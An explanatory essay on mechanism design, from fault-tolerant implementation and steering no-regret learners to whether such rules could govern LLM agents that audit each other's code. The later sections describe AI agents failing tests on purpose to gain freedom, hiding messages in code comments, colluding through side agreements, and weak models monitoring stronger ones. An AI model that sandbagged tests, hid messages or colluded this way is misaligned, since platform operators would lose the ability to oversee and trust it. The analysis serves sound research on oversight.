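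Maskin's mechanism isn't designed for agents who reason only a few steps or learn by trial. If one of five workers sends a nonsensical report, any other worker can trigger the contest over the highest number by also dissenting, so honesty may no longer be a best reply.

With at least three agents, a goal can be implemented in this way if it satisfies no-veto power and *k*-monotonicity, and if

> *k* < *n*/2 − 1.

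In essence, under *k*-monotonicity the designer can drop an outcome only if it falls in the rankings of at least *k* + 1 agents, so at least one non-faulty agent has a reason to expose a harmful lie. This suits goals that depend on facts affecting everyone, such as whether a job is easy. The bound on *k* ensures that the remaining agents are still a majority if all the faulty agents and one non-faulty agent deviate. Tolerating one faulty agent therefore requires at least five agents, and tolerating three requires at least nine.

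*Direct Implementation* argues that rational players who expect some others to be irrational will probably settle on a fault-tolerant equilibrium, if there is one. Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, find that some kinds of large game have this tolerance without special design. A hunt that fails if any one of 100 hunters is missing does not have it.

### Learning can go in circles

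People who play a game repeatedly may not reason about one another, and may just choose the best response to what the others did last time. If such players stop changing their actions, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, but they may never stop, even if the game has only one equilibrium.

In Maskin's three-by-three game from the first section, for example, if play starts at a1 with b1 and the players take turns to reply, starting with the row player, they move to a3, b3, a1 and b1. They repeat these four moves forever and never reach the equilibrium, a2 with b2.

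### Charges that make learning settle

A designer can sometimes change how players react to one another without changing the equilibrium outcome, as the rules that Groves and Ledyard proposed in 1977 do. In a simple version, two neighbours each submit a number of hours, *m*₁ and *m*₂, which may be negative, and their building is heated for the sum. Each pays half the bill. Given that split, the first wants 12 hours in total and the second wants 8, and each loses half the square of any difference from that ideal. The efficient total is 10. With no further rules, the first would always raise the total to 12 and the second would always cut it to 8, so they would never settle.

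The designer therefore charges each neighbour *g*(*m*₁ − *m*₂)²/2. Their best replies are now

> *m*₁ = [12 + (*g* − 1)*m*₂]/(1 + *g*) and *m*₂ = [8 + (*g* − 1)*m*₁]/(1 + *g*).

Solving these together gives a total of 10 for any positive *g*. But the path to it depends on *g*. Suppose both start at 0 and then, in each round, reply to the other's last number:

| Total hours in round | *g* = 0.25 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 3 |
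|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16.00 | 10 | 5.00 |
| **2** | 6.40 | 10 | 7.50 |
| **3** | 12.16 | 10 | 8.75 |
| **4** | 8.70 | 10 | 9.38 |
| **5** | 10.78 | 10 | 9.69 |

With a weak charge, each neighbour cuts his number when the other raises his, and both overshoot. When *g* = 1, neither has to react to the other. With a stronger charge, each changes his number in the same direction as the other but by less, and the total rises steadily. In equilibrium each pays an extra charge of 2/*g*, so a stronger charge costs them less but takes longer to work. The designer can return this money to the group only if there are three or more neighbours.

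When *g* is at least 1, the messages are strategic complements, and economists call the game supermodular. In such games, many kinds of learning end up between the lowest and highest equilibria, so they reach the equilibrium if there is only one. Yan Chen and Robert Gazzale tested this in 2004 with a mechanism that fines two parties for proposing different prices. Play converged much better when the fine was large enough, or nearly large enough, to make the game supermodular than when it was far too small. Raising the fine well beyond that point did not significantly improve convergence.

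Complementarity alone doesn't keep learners out of a bad equilibrium, since the stag hunt is supermodular and learners there may settle on hare. In 2010 Laurent Mathevet showed how to add payments that make a mechanism supermodular when agents have private information. The payments keep the complementarities as weak as possible so that the lowest and highest equilibria stay close together.

Paul Healy and Mathevet argued in 2012 that a designer should instead aim for a contraction, where a change in the others' messages always moves an agent's best reply by less than that change. Errors then shrink in every round, as they do in all three columns of the table. They studied mechanisms that give market allocations or, for public goods, the counterpart in which each person pays according to what the last unit is worth to him. No such mechanism is a contraction if each agent sends only one number,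 but mechanisms with richer messages can be.

William Sandholm's congestion prices (2002) charge drivers for the delay they cause others. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a bypass that always takes 10 minutes and a bridge that takes *n*/10 minutes when *n* of them use it. Without a toll, nearly all take the bridge and save almost no time. Each extra car delays the others on the bridge by *n*/10 minutes in total, so the planner charges a toll worth that much time. Drivers now switch until about 50 use the bridge, and the average journey falls to 7.5 minutes. Each switch that benefits a driver also lowers total travel time, so drivers can't keep cycling through the same choices. The planner only needs to count cars and know how traffic causes delay, not what each driver wants.

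Antonio Cabrales and Roberto Serrano (2011) studied goals in general, with agents who move towards any better reply, not necessarily the best one. A close variant of Maskin monotonicity is again the central condition, so the designer can't avoid it even when agents learn by trial.

All these results assume that people don't try to influence what others learn. A neighbour who expects the other to follow him might hold out for longer hours on purpose.

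### Paying learners to change course

Computer scientists usually assume less about how players learn. A player's regret after *T* rounds is what his best fixed action would have earned him minus what he earned. A learning method is no-regret if regret per round falls to zero, whatever the other players do. Many standard algorithms are no-regret, typically with total regret that grows like √*T*. But players who use them can still settle on a bad equilibrium.

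*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who can pay players but not fine them. She knows the game and an upper bound on the players' regret. She wants them to play a chosen equilibrium in almost every round while her average payment falls to zero.

The village promises 4 to a hunter left alone with the stag, so hunting stag always pays 1 more than hunting hare. A hunter's regret therefore equals the number of times he has hunted hare. If his regret after *T* rounds is at most 2√*T*, he hunts hare at most 2,000 times in a million rounds. The village then pays the other hunter at most 8,000, or 0.008 per round.

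If a player's part in the target is only weakly best, the mediator must also pay a small bonus α for playing it. A smaller bonus costs less per round but allows more deviations, up to about *R*(*T*)/α, where *R*(*T*) is the limit on regret over *T* rounds. With the best choice of α, both the average payment and the share of wrong play fall like *T*^(−1/4), so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

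The mediator can't do this with a fixed total budget, however large. The proof describes players who stay in the bad equilibrium unless the current offers make it unsustainable, in which case they take the money. Each payment uses up part of the budget, and when it runs out they return to the bad equilibrium for good. Their regret stays within the √*T* limit throughout. Monderer and Tennenholtz's promises could cost nothing because their agents avoided dominated strategies from the start, whereas learners may have to be paid before they change their behavior.

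Steering players is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only what happened, not what players would have done elsewhere. Suppose *n* hunters usually hunt alone, where hare is the better choice, but sometimes hunt as a group, and they can't tell which. In a group they choose in turn, and the hunt ends as soon as one chooses hare. If everyone hunts hare, the mediator could pay hunters for choosing stag when alone, but she would have to keep paying after they had learned to cooperate. She could instead pay only a hunter who opens a group hunt with stag when the next hunter chooses hare. This happens so rarely that the payment must exceed about *n*/2, so no fixed cap on payments works for every game. If the cap can grow with *T*, steering is possible, but the guaranteed upper bound on the average payment falls only like *T*^(−1/8).

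If the target requires players to randomise, the mediator may also need to give them private recommendations, because payments that vanish on average can't always steer them to it. Recommendations let her reach such targets, since following a recommendation becomes a pure strategy.

### Steering without knowing what players want

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the principal learns the players' payoffs while paying them. She runs a learning algorithm that tries to keep a player's total reward as low as possible. If he values one action 0.3 more than a second, her average payments end up favouring the second by about 0.3, which reveals the difference. Simply raising the payment for an unpopular action until he switches could mislead her, because a learner may still be reacting to old payments. Once she has learned the payoffs, she can steer the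 players almost as well, in the long run, as if she had known the game from the start.

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) combines payments with public signals for two investors who are unsure of the state of the world. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, study games with several moves, where the mediator doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only what happened. Their algorithm learns the payoffs, finds the best target and steers players towards it, answering a question Zhang and colleagues left open.

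Their result needs a stronger assumption about the players. The mediator labels each round, and every player must keep a separate memory for each label and have low regret under each one. This stops payments made while the mediator is still learning the game from distorting later play, but people may let what happened under one label affect how they play under another. The guaranteed fall in average payments is also slow. Over *T* rounds they shrink like *T*^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors, so making them ten times smaller takes about 100 million times as many rounds.

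## Whether these designs could govern AI agents

AI agents, programs built on language models that can use tools and act for their owners, have begun to negotiate and trade with other companies' agents. More than 150 organisations have adopted a shared message format called Agent2Agent, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026). The paper points out that the format covers how agents find and message one another but doesn't make their deals efficient or hard to manipulate. A platform that hosts such agents has to supply rules that do.

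Suppose a platform hires ten agents from ten owners to build a program. Each agent writes one module, audits another agent's module, and reports either a fault, which the module's writer repairs, or "no problem". The computing time for a careful audit costs the agent 1. A module has a 50% chance of working if nobody has read it, and always works after a careful audit. The program works only if all ten modules work, in which case the platform pays each agent 2.20.

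If all ten audit carefully, each earns 1.20, and an agent that skips its audit earns 1.10, so careful auditing is an equilibrium. If all ten instead report "no problem" without reading anything, the program works once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that audits alone pays 1 to double that chance, so all ten skipping the audit is also an equilibrium. This is Winter's team problem, so public ranked bonuses totalling just over 2,046 would remove the bad equilibrium, as would private ones totalling about 100. Both schemes rest on assumptions that may not hold for software.

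### What the agents want

A designer usually doesn't know an agent's preferences but can list the possibilities. With people the list can be short, because nearly everyone wants money. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a designer who is unsure what an AI agent wants, what it can do and what it knows. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using rewards, so it is often unclear what the finished model pursues. Bergemann and colleagues suggest treating "preferences" as shorthand for a stable pattern of choices. They add that measured preferences can depend on the wording of the instructions.

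Software is easier to test than people, since a platform could run each agent through thousands of trial audits before hiring it. An agent may do badly on purpose, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its abilities. Bergemann and colleagues use this asymmetry to study a designer who tests an agent and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable agents are also less biased, the designer does as well as if she had known the agent's abilities and bias already. If more capable agents are more biased, testing doesn't help, because those agents would fail on purpose to get the freedom meant for weaker ones, so she does best to give every agent the same permissions.

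An owner can also cheat on a test by combining models. Suppose auditors must catch at least 60 per cent of security faults and 60 per cent of arithmetic faults. One model catches 90 per cent of security faults and 40 per cent of arithmetic faults, and a second does the reverse. Each fails on its own, but an owner who tosses a coin to choose between them for each module catches 65 per cent of each kind on average and passes. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that a regulator who can see only how a provider's models behave can exclude every provider that breaks the rules and keep every provider that follows them only if any mixture of failing models also fails. Checklists of separate requirements typically violate this condition.

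Rewards and fines must also matter to the agents. The platform pays the owners, and these payments affect an agent only if its owner has trained or instructed it to earn them. A developer who trains the agents herself can use numerical reward signals instead of money, and Bergemann and colleagues treat such rewards as free and unlimited. A bonus of 1,024 would then cost no more than a bonus of 2, which would remove the main objection to Winter's scheme. But our platform didn't train the ten agents, so it has to pay in money, and it can't fine an owner more than it can collect.

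### What the agents know and can prove

Many of the designs assume that all the agents know the state. Ten agents can read the same code in minutes, and they can often prove what they find. For example, an agent that finds a fault can submit a failing test, a short program that makes the module fail, and the platform can run it automatically.

This allows a much cheaper scheme, in which the platform drops the bonuses and pays an auditor just over 2 for a failing test. A careful audit finds a fault half the time, so it earns just over 1 on average, which covers its cost whatever the other nine agents do. Careful auditing is therefore a dominant strategy and the only equilibrium, and the platform expects to pay just over 10 in total instead of 2,046. The scheme works only for faults that a test can demonstrate.

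Similar models may also make similar mistakes. If all ten agents overlook the same security hole, all ten can honestly report "no problem", and no reward for exposing it will help because none of them has found it.

Winter's bonuses can fail when modules share faults, even if every fault is easy to find. Suppose one model wrote all ten modules, and half the time they all contain the same flaw. Each careful audit repairs one module, so the program works half the time unless all ten audits are careful. An agent that expects even one other to skip its audit gains nothing by doing its own, so no bonus for success, however large, can remove the equilibrium in which nobody audits. Paying auditors for failing tests still works, because an auditor's payment doesn't depend on the other modules.

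### Threats that a program carries out

Off-path penalties deter agents only if the agents believe the designer would impose them. A platform can take deposits in advance and have a program deduct fines, so nobody has to decide whether to be lenient. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, emphasises that a designer may also be able to restrict an agent's tools, communication channels, computing power or deployment. A designer with this control can reward or punish an agent's behaviour by changing its later permissions.

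Tian assumes that the designer commits to these rules in advance, but whoever runs the platform can probably rewrite the program, and may not want to shut out ten agents that customers rely on. A single malfunction can also trigger the automatic penalties, so they are as vulnerable to accidents as the village's promises to its hunters.

### An owner with many names

The designs also take the list of agents as given, but an owner can copy a program in seconds, which nobody can do with a human worker.

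Suppose the platform divides the work among all the agents that register, and one owner enters a second agent under a false name. With eleven modules instead of ten, the ranked bonuses run from just over 2 to just over 2,048, and their total rises from about 2,046 to about 4,094. If the platform ranks the agents at random, the owner's expected bonuses rise from about 205 to about 744, while the extra audit costs him 1. Other owners can do the same, and each new name roughly doubles the platform's bill.

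Owners can also withdraw an agent and register a copy under a new name. An agent in last place gets a bonus of just over 2, but the copy might get a place worth 1,024. The owner therefore has little reason to accept the low bonus, and the ranking may never settle.

The platform can't simply adjust the bonuses, because it doesn't know how many owners there are. If one owner secretly runs all ten agents, bonuses totalling just over 10 are enough to make him audit every module, since he doesn't have to worry about what the other agents will do. But if ten separate owners shared that total, each would get about 1, and each needs at least 2 for careful auditing to be an equilibrium at all.

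Designs that compare reports have a similar weakness. The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism follows the majority if only one agent disagrees, but an owner can use two names to submit two dissenting reports. Eliaz's fault-tolerant design tolerates at most three faulty agents out of ten, so an owner who controls four can defeat it.

The payment for failing tests is less vulnerable to copying, because it doesn't depend on the number of agents. An owner with two agents could still have one plant a fault and the other report it. The platform could fine the writer as much as it pays the auditor, but the owner may have deleted the writer and disappeared by then. Linking each agent to a registered company and taking a deposit would make the fine harder to escape.

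### Side agreements

Designs based on Nash equilibrium also don't account for agreements among several agents. In the audit example, an agreement among the owners would do no harm, because all ten earn more when the program works. But an agreement would be dangerous if the customer cancelled the project after any reported fault, because all ten might then prefer to stay silent.

Software makes such agreements easier to keep. Agents that can inspect one another's code may be able to check what the others will do, and a program can hold the money until everyone has done their part. The same tools would help an outsider who wants to buy ten reports of "no problem" with promises that never come due, by making his promises automatic.

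The platform can log and restrict the agents' messages more fully than most employers can with their staff. But agents might hide messages in places the platform doesn't check, such as comments in the code they exchange.

### How language models behave under such rules

A language model may be able to work through a hundred rounds of iterated dominance, which few students manage, but it must also expect the other agents to do so. If all ten agents run the same model and know this, each may expect the others to choose as it does. All ten would then audit carefully, since each would get 1.20 instead of almost nothing. But in the manager's quota example, where a shared lie pays more than the truth, the same expectation would lead the agents to lie.

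So far, experiments have tested simpler rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to match five applicants with five institutions, such as job seekers with companies. It ran 100 trials for each combination of rules, preferences and setting. In some trials the agents negotiated freely, and in others the applicants submitted rankings and a mechanism matched them.

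One of the mechanisms was deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to institutions in the order they rank them and each institution provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for applicants. In every setting, at least 86 per cent of the resulting matchings were stable, meaning that no applicant and institution would both prefer each other to their current matches. When the experimenters instead paired agents at random to negotiate, no more than 60 per cent were stable in any setting. Negotiation worked better when applicants chose whom to approach, with nearly every matching stable in a few settings.

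The models also ranked honestly more often than people had in earlier experiments:

| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferred acceptance** | 95% | about 55% |
| **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance** | 87% | about 70% |
| **Random serial dictatorship** | 99–100% | 40–60% |

In the efficiency-adjusted version, applicants can sometimes gain by lying. In a random serial dictatorship, applicants choose one at a time in random order, and honesty is a dominant strategy. The comparison between people and models is loose for random serial dictatorship because they received different instructions.

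These results don't show that the models can follow long chains of reasoning. GPT-5.2 ran with its extra reasoning switched off, and both models may have ranked honestly because that seemed to be the task, or because they had seen similar mechanisms in their training data. In top trading cycles, where applicants in effect swap their priorities at different institutions, honesty is again a dominant strategy, but Gemini's rate of honest ranking was typically only 70 to 90 per cent. The models were also slightly less honest when the problem was about jobs than about schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same. A designer who lists an agent's possible preferences would have to allow for such effects.

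Albayaydh and Zhao tested two older and smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, in second-price auctions, 30 for each model. Three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won every time. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always 90, but Llama 3.1 bid its true value in only one auction, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's incentive guarantees don't automatically carry over to the agents' behaviour.

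Llama 3.1's errors were harmless in this auction, because any bid above 65 wins at the same price if the other bidders are honest. Such errors would matter more in a mechanism that relies on small margins. In Glazer and Rosenthal's red and blue game, for example, each step of the argument depends on a gain of 0.20.

Agreement among three agents was much harder to reach. When Albayaydh and Zhao asked three agents to divide five tasks, the agents agreed in only 1 of 24 attempts. This seems partly due to how the experiment was set up. In two-party bargaining, a program that checked every message against the rules before delivering it made the results more consistent for both models.

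Neither experiment examined whether a mechanism removes bad equilibria. There seems to be no published test of unique implementation with AI agents, though one may exist. Researchers could test this by showing ten agents a record of earlier rounds in which everyone reported "no problem", then comparing how often the agents start auditing under equal bonuses and under ranked ones.

### What the new theory proves

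Bergemann and colleagues extend the revelation principle to AI agents that report their types and then choose their own actions. A direct mechanism must therefore also give these agents a reason to follow the designer's recommendations. The result also covers groups of agents, but like the original principle it secures only partial implementation, and Bergemann and colleagues leave robust full implementation to future work. Tian's revelation principle covers relationships that develop over time, but it also concerns incentive compatibility, not uniqueness.

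One of their designs scores each agent's report by how well it predicts the reports of others. It can make any feasible rule an equilibrium outcome if an agent's beliefs about the others differ with its type, and if rewards are free and unlimited. We can read their two-agent example as an audit. A program is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, neither auditor finds anything, and if it is faulty, exactly one of them, chosen by chance, finds the fault. The platform wants to release only sound programs, while both agents always want a release. Rewards cancel this preference, so that only the scores matter:

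| | Other agent says "clean" | Other agent says "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent says "clean"** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent says "fault"** | 1 | −1 |

An auditor that has found nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has found nothing either. If the other is honest, the first auditor expects 5/9 from saying "clean" and 1/3 from saying "fault". An auditor that has found a fault knows that the other hasn't, so it gets 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium.

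Two agents that always say "clean" are not in equilibrium, because either could raise its score from 7/9 to 1 by claiming a fault. But there is a bad equilibrium in which one agent always says "fault" and the other always says "clean". The first would drop from 1 to 7/9 by switching to "clean", and the second would drop from 1/9 to −1 by switching to "fault". In this equilibrium, the platform never releases a program, although half of them are sound.

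Bergemann and colleagues prove that a design linking two agents' rewards has only one equilibrium. Suppose two auditors estimate how many hours a repair will take. One wants to report 10 hours too many and the other 10 too few, and each loses the square of the difference between its report and the figure it wants to give. The platform charges each of them 4.5 times the square of the difference between their reports. In the only equilibrium, one report is 1 hour too high and the other 1 hour too low. A larger charge would bring both reports closer to the true number. For any pair of equal and opposite biases, this charge reduces the errors in the reports to a tenth of the biases, so the platform doesn't have to know how large the biases are.

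The general theorem covers two agents whose biases are linked by a known curve, with one bias falling as the other rises. This is a strong requirement, because similar training may well give agents similar biases. If both auditors wanted to report 10 hours too few, they could do so without penalty because their reports would agree. Bergemann and colleagues note that their design can't fully correct biases that vary independently, and leave open how best to link the rewards in that case.

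They also obtain a unique result for a weak model that monitors a stronger one. The monitor knows the stronger model's bias, perhaps from reading its written reasoning, and chooses a reward scheme for it from a menu. Each scheme cancels one particular bias and also rewards certain extreme actions, which the stronger model would take only if the monitor had chosen the wrong scheme. These actions are so bad for the monitor that its only best choice is the right scheme, even if the monitor is biased too, as long as the designer knows a limit on that bias. The design avoids the ten auditors' problem because a single monitor doesn't have to predict what other monitors will do. But the designer must be willing to let the extreme actions happen if the monitor makes a mistake.

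### Who expects this to work

Bergemann and colleagues argue that mechanism design may work for AI systems whose internal workings are opaque, because economists can study and shape human incentives without understanding how the brain produces each choice. They expect commercial pressure to make the systems' choices more coherent, which would bring the systems closer to the agents in the theory. Hoshino and colleagues report results that give this view some support, although they call matching theory a useful but incomplete guide.

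Albayaydh and Zhao are more cautious, because the same auction produced perfectly truthful winning bids from one model and almost none from another. An owner could therefore change how a mechanism performs by replacing the model behind an agent, even if the rules stay the same. Their preferred remedy is to check messages as the agents send them. This can enforce the format and order of moves, but it can't verify that a message such as "no problem" is true.

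A platform can avoid much of this uncertainty when faults can be proved. If it pays for failing tests, the ten agents don't need to trust one another or reason about one another's choices. But no test can show that a module is badly organised or that its documentation is misleading. To find such faults, the platform has to compare the agents' opinions, which makes it vulnerable to false names, shared blind spots and side agreements.
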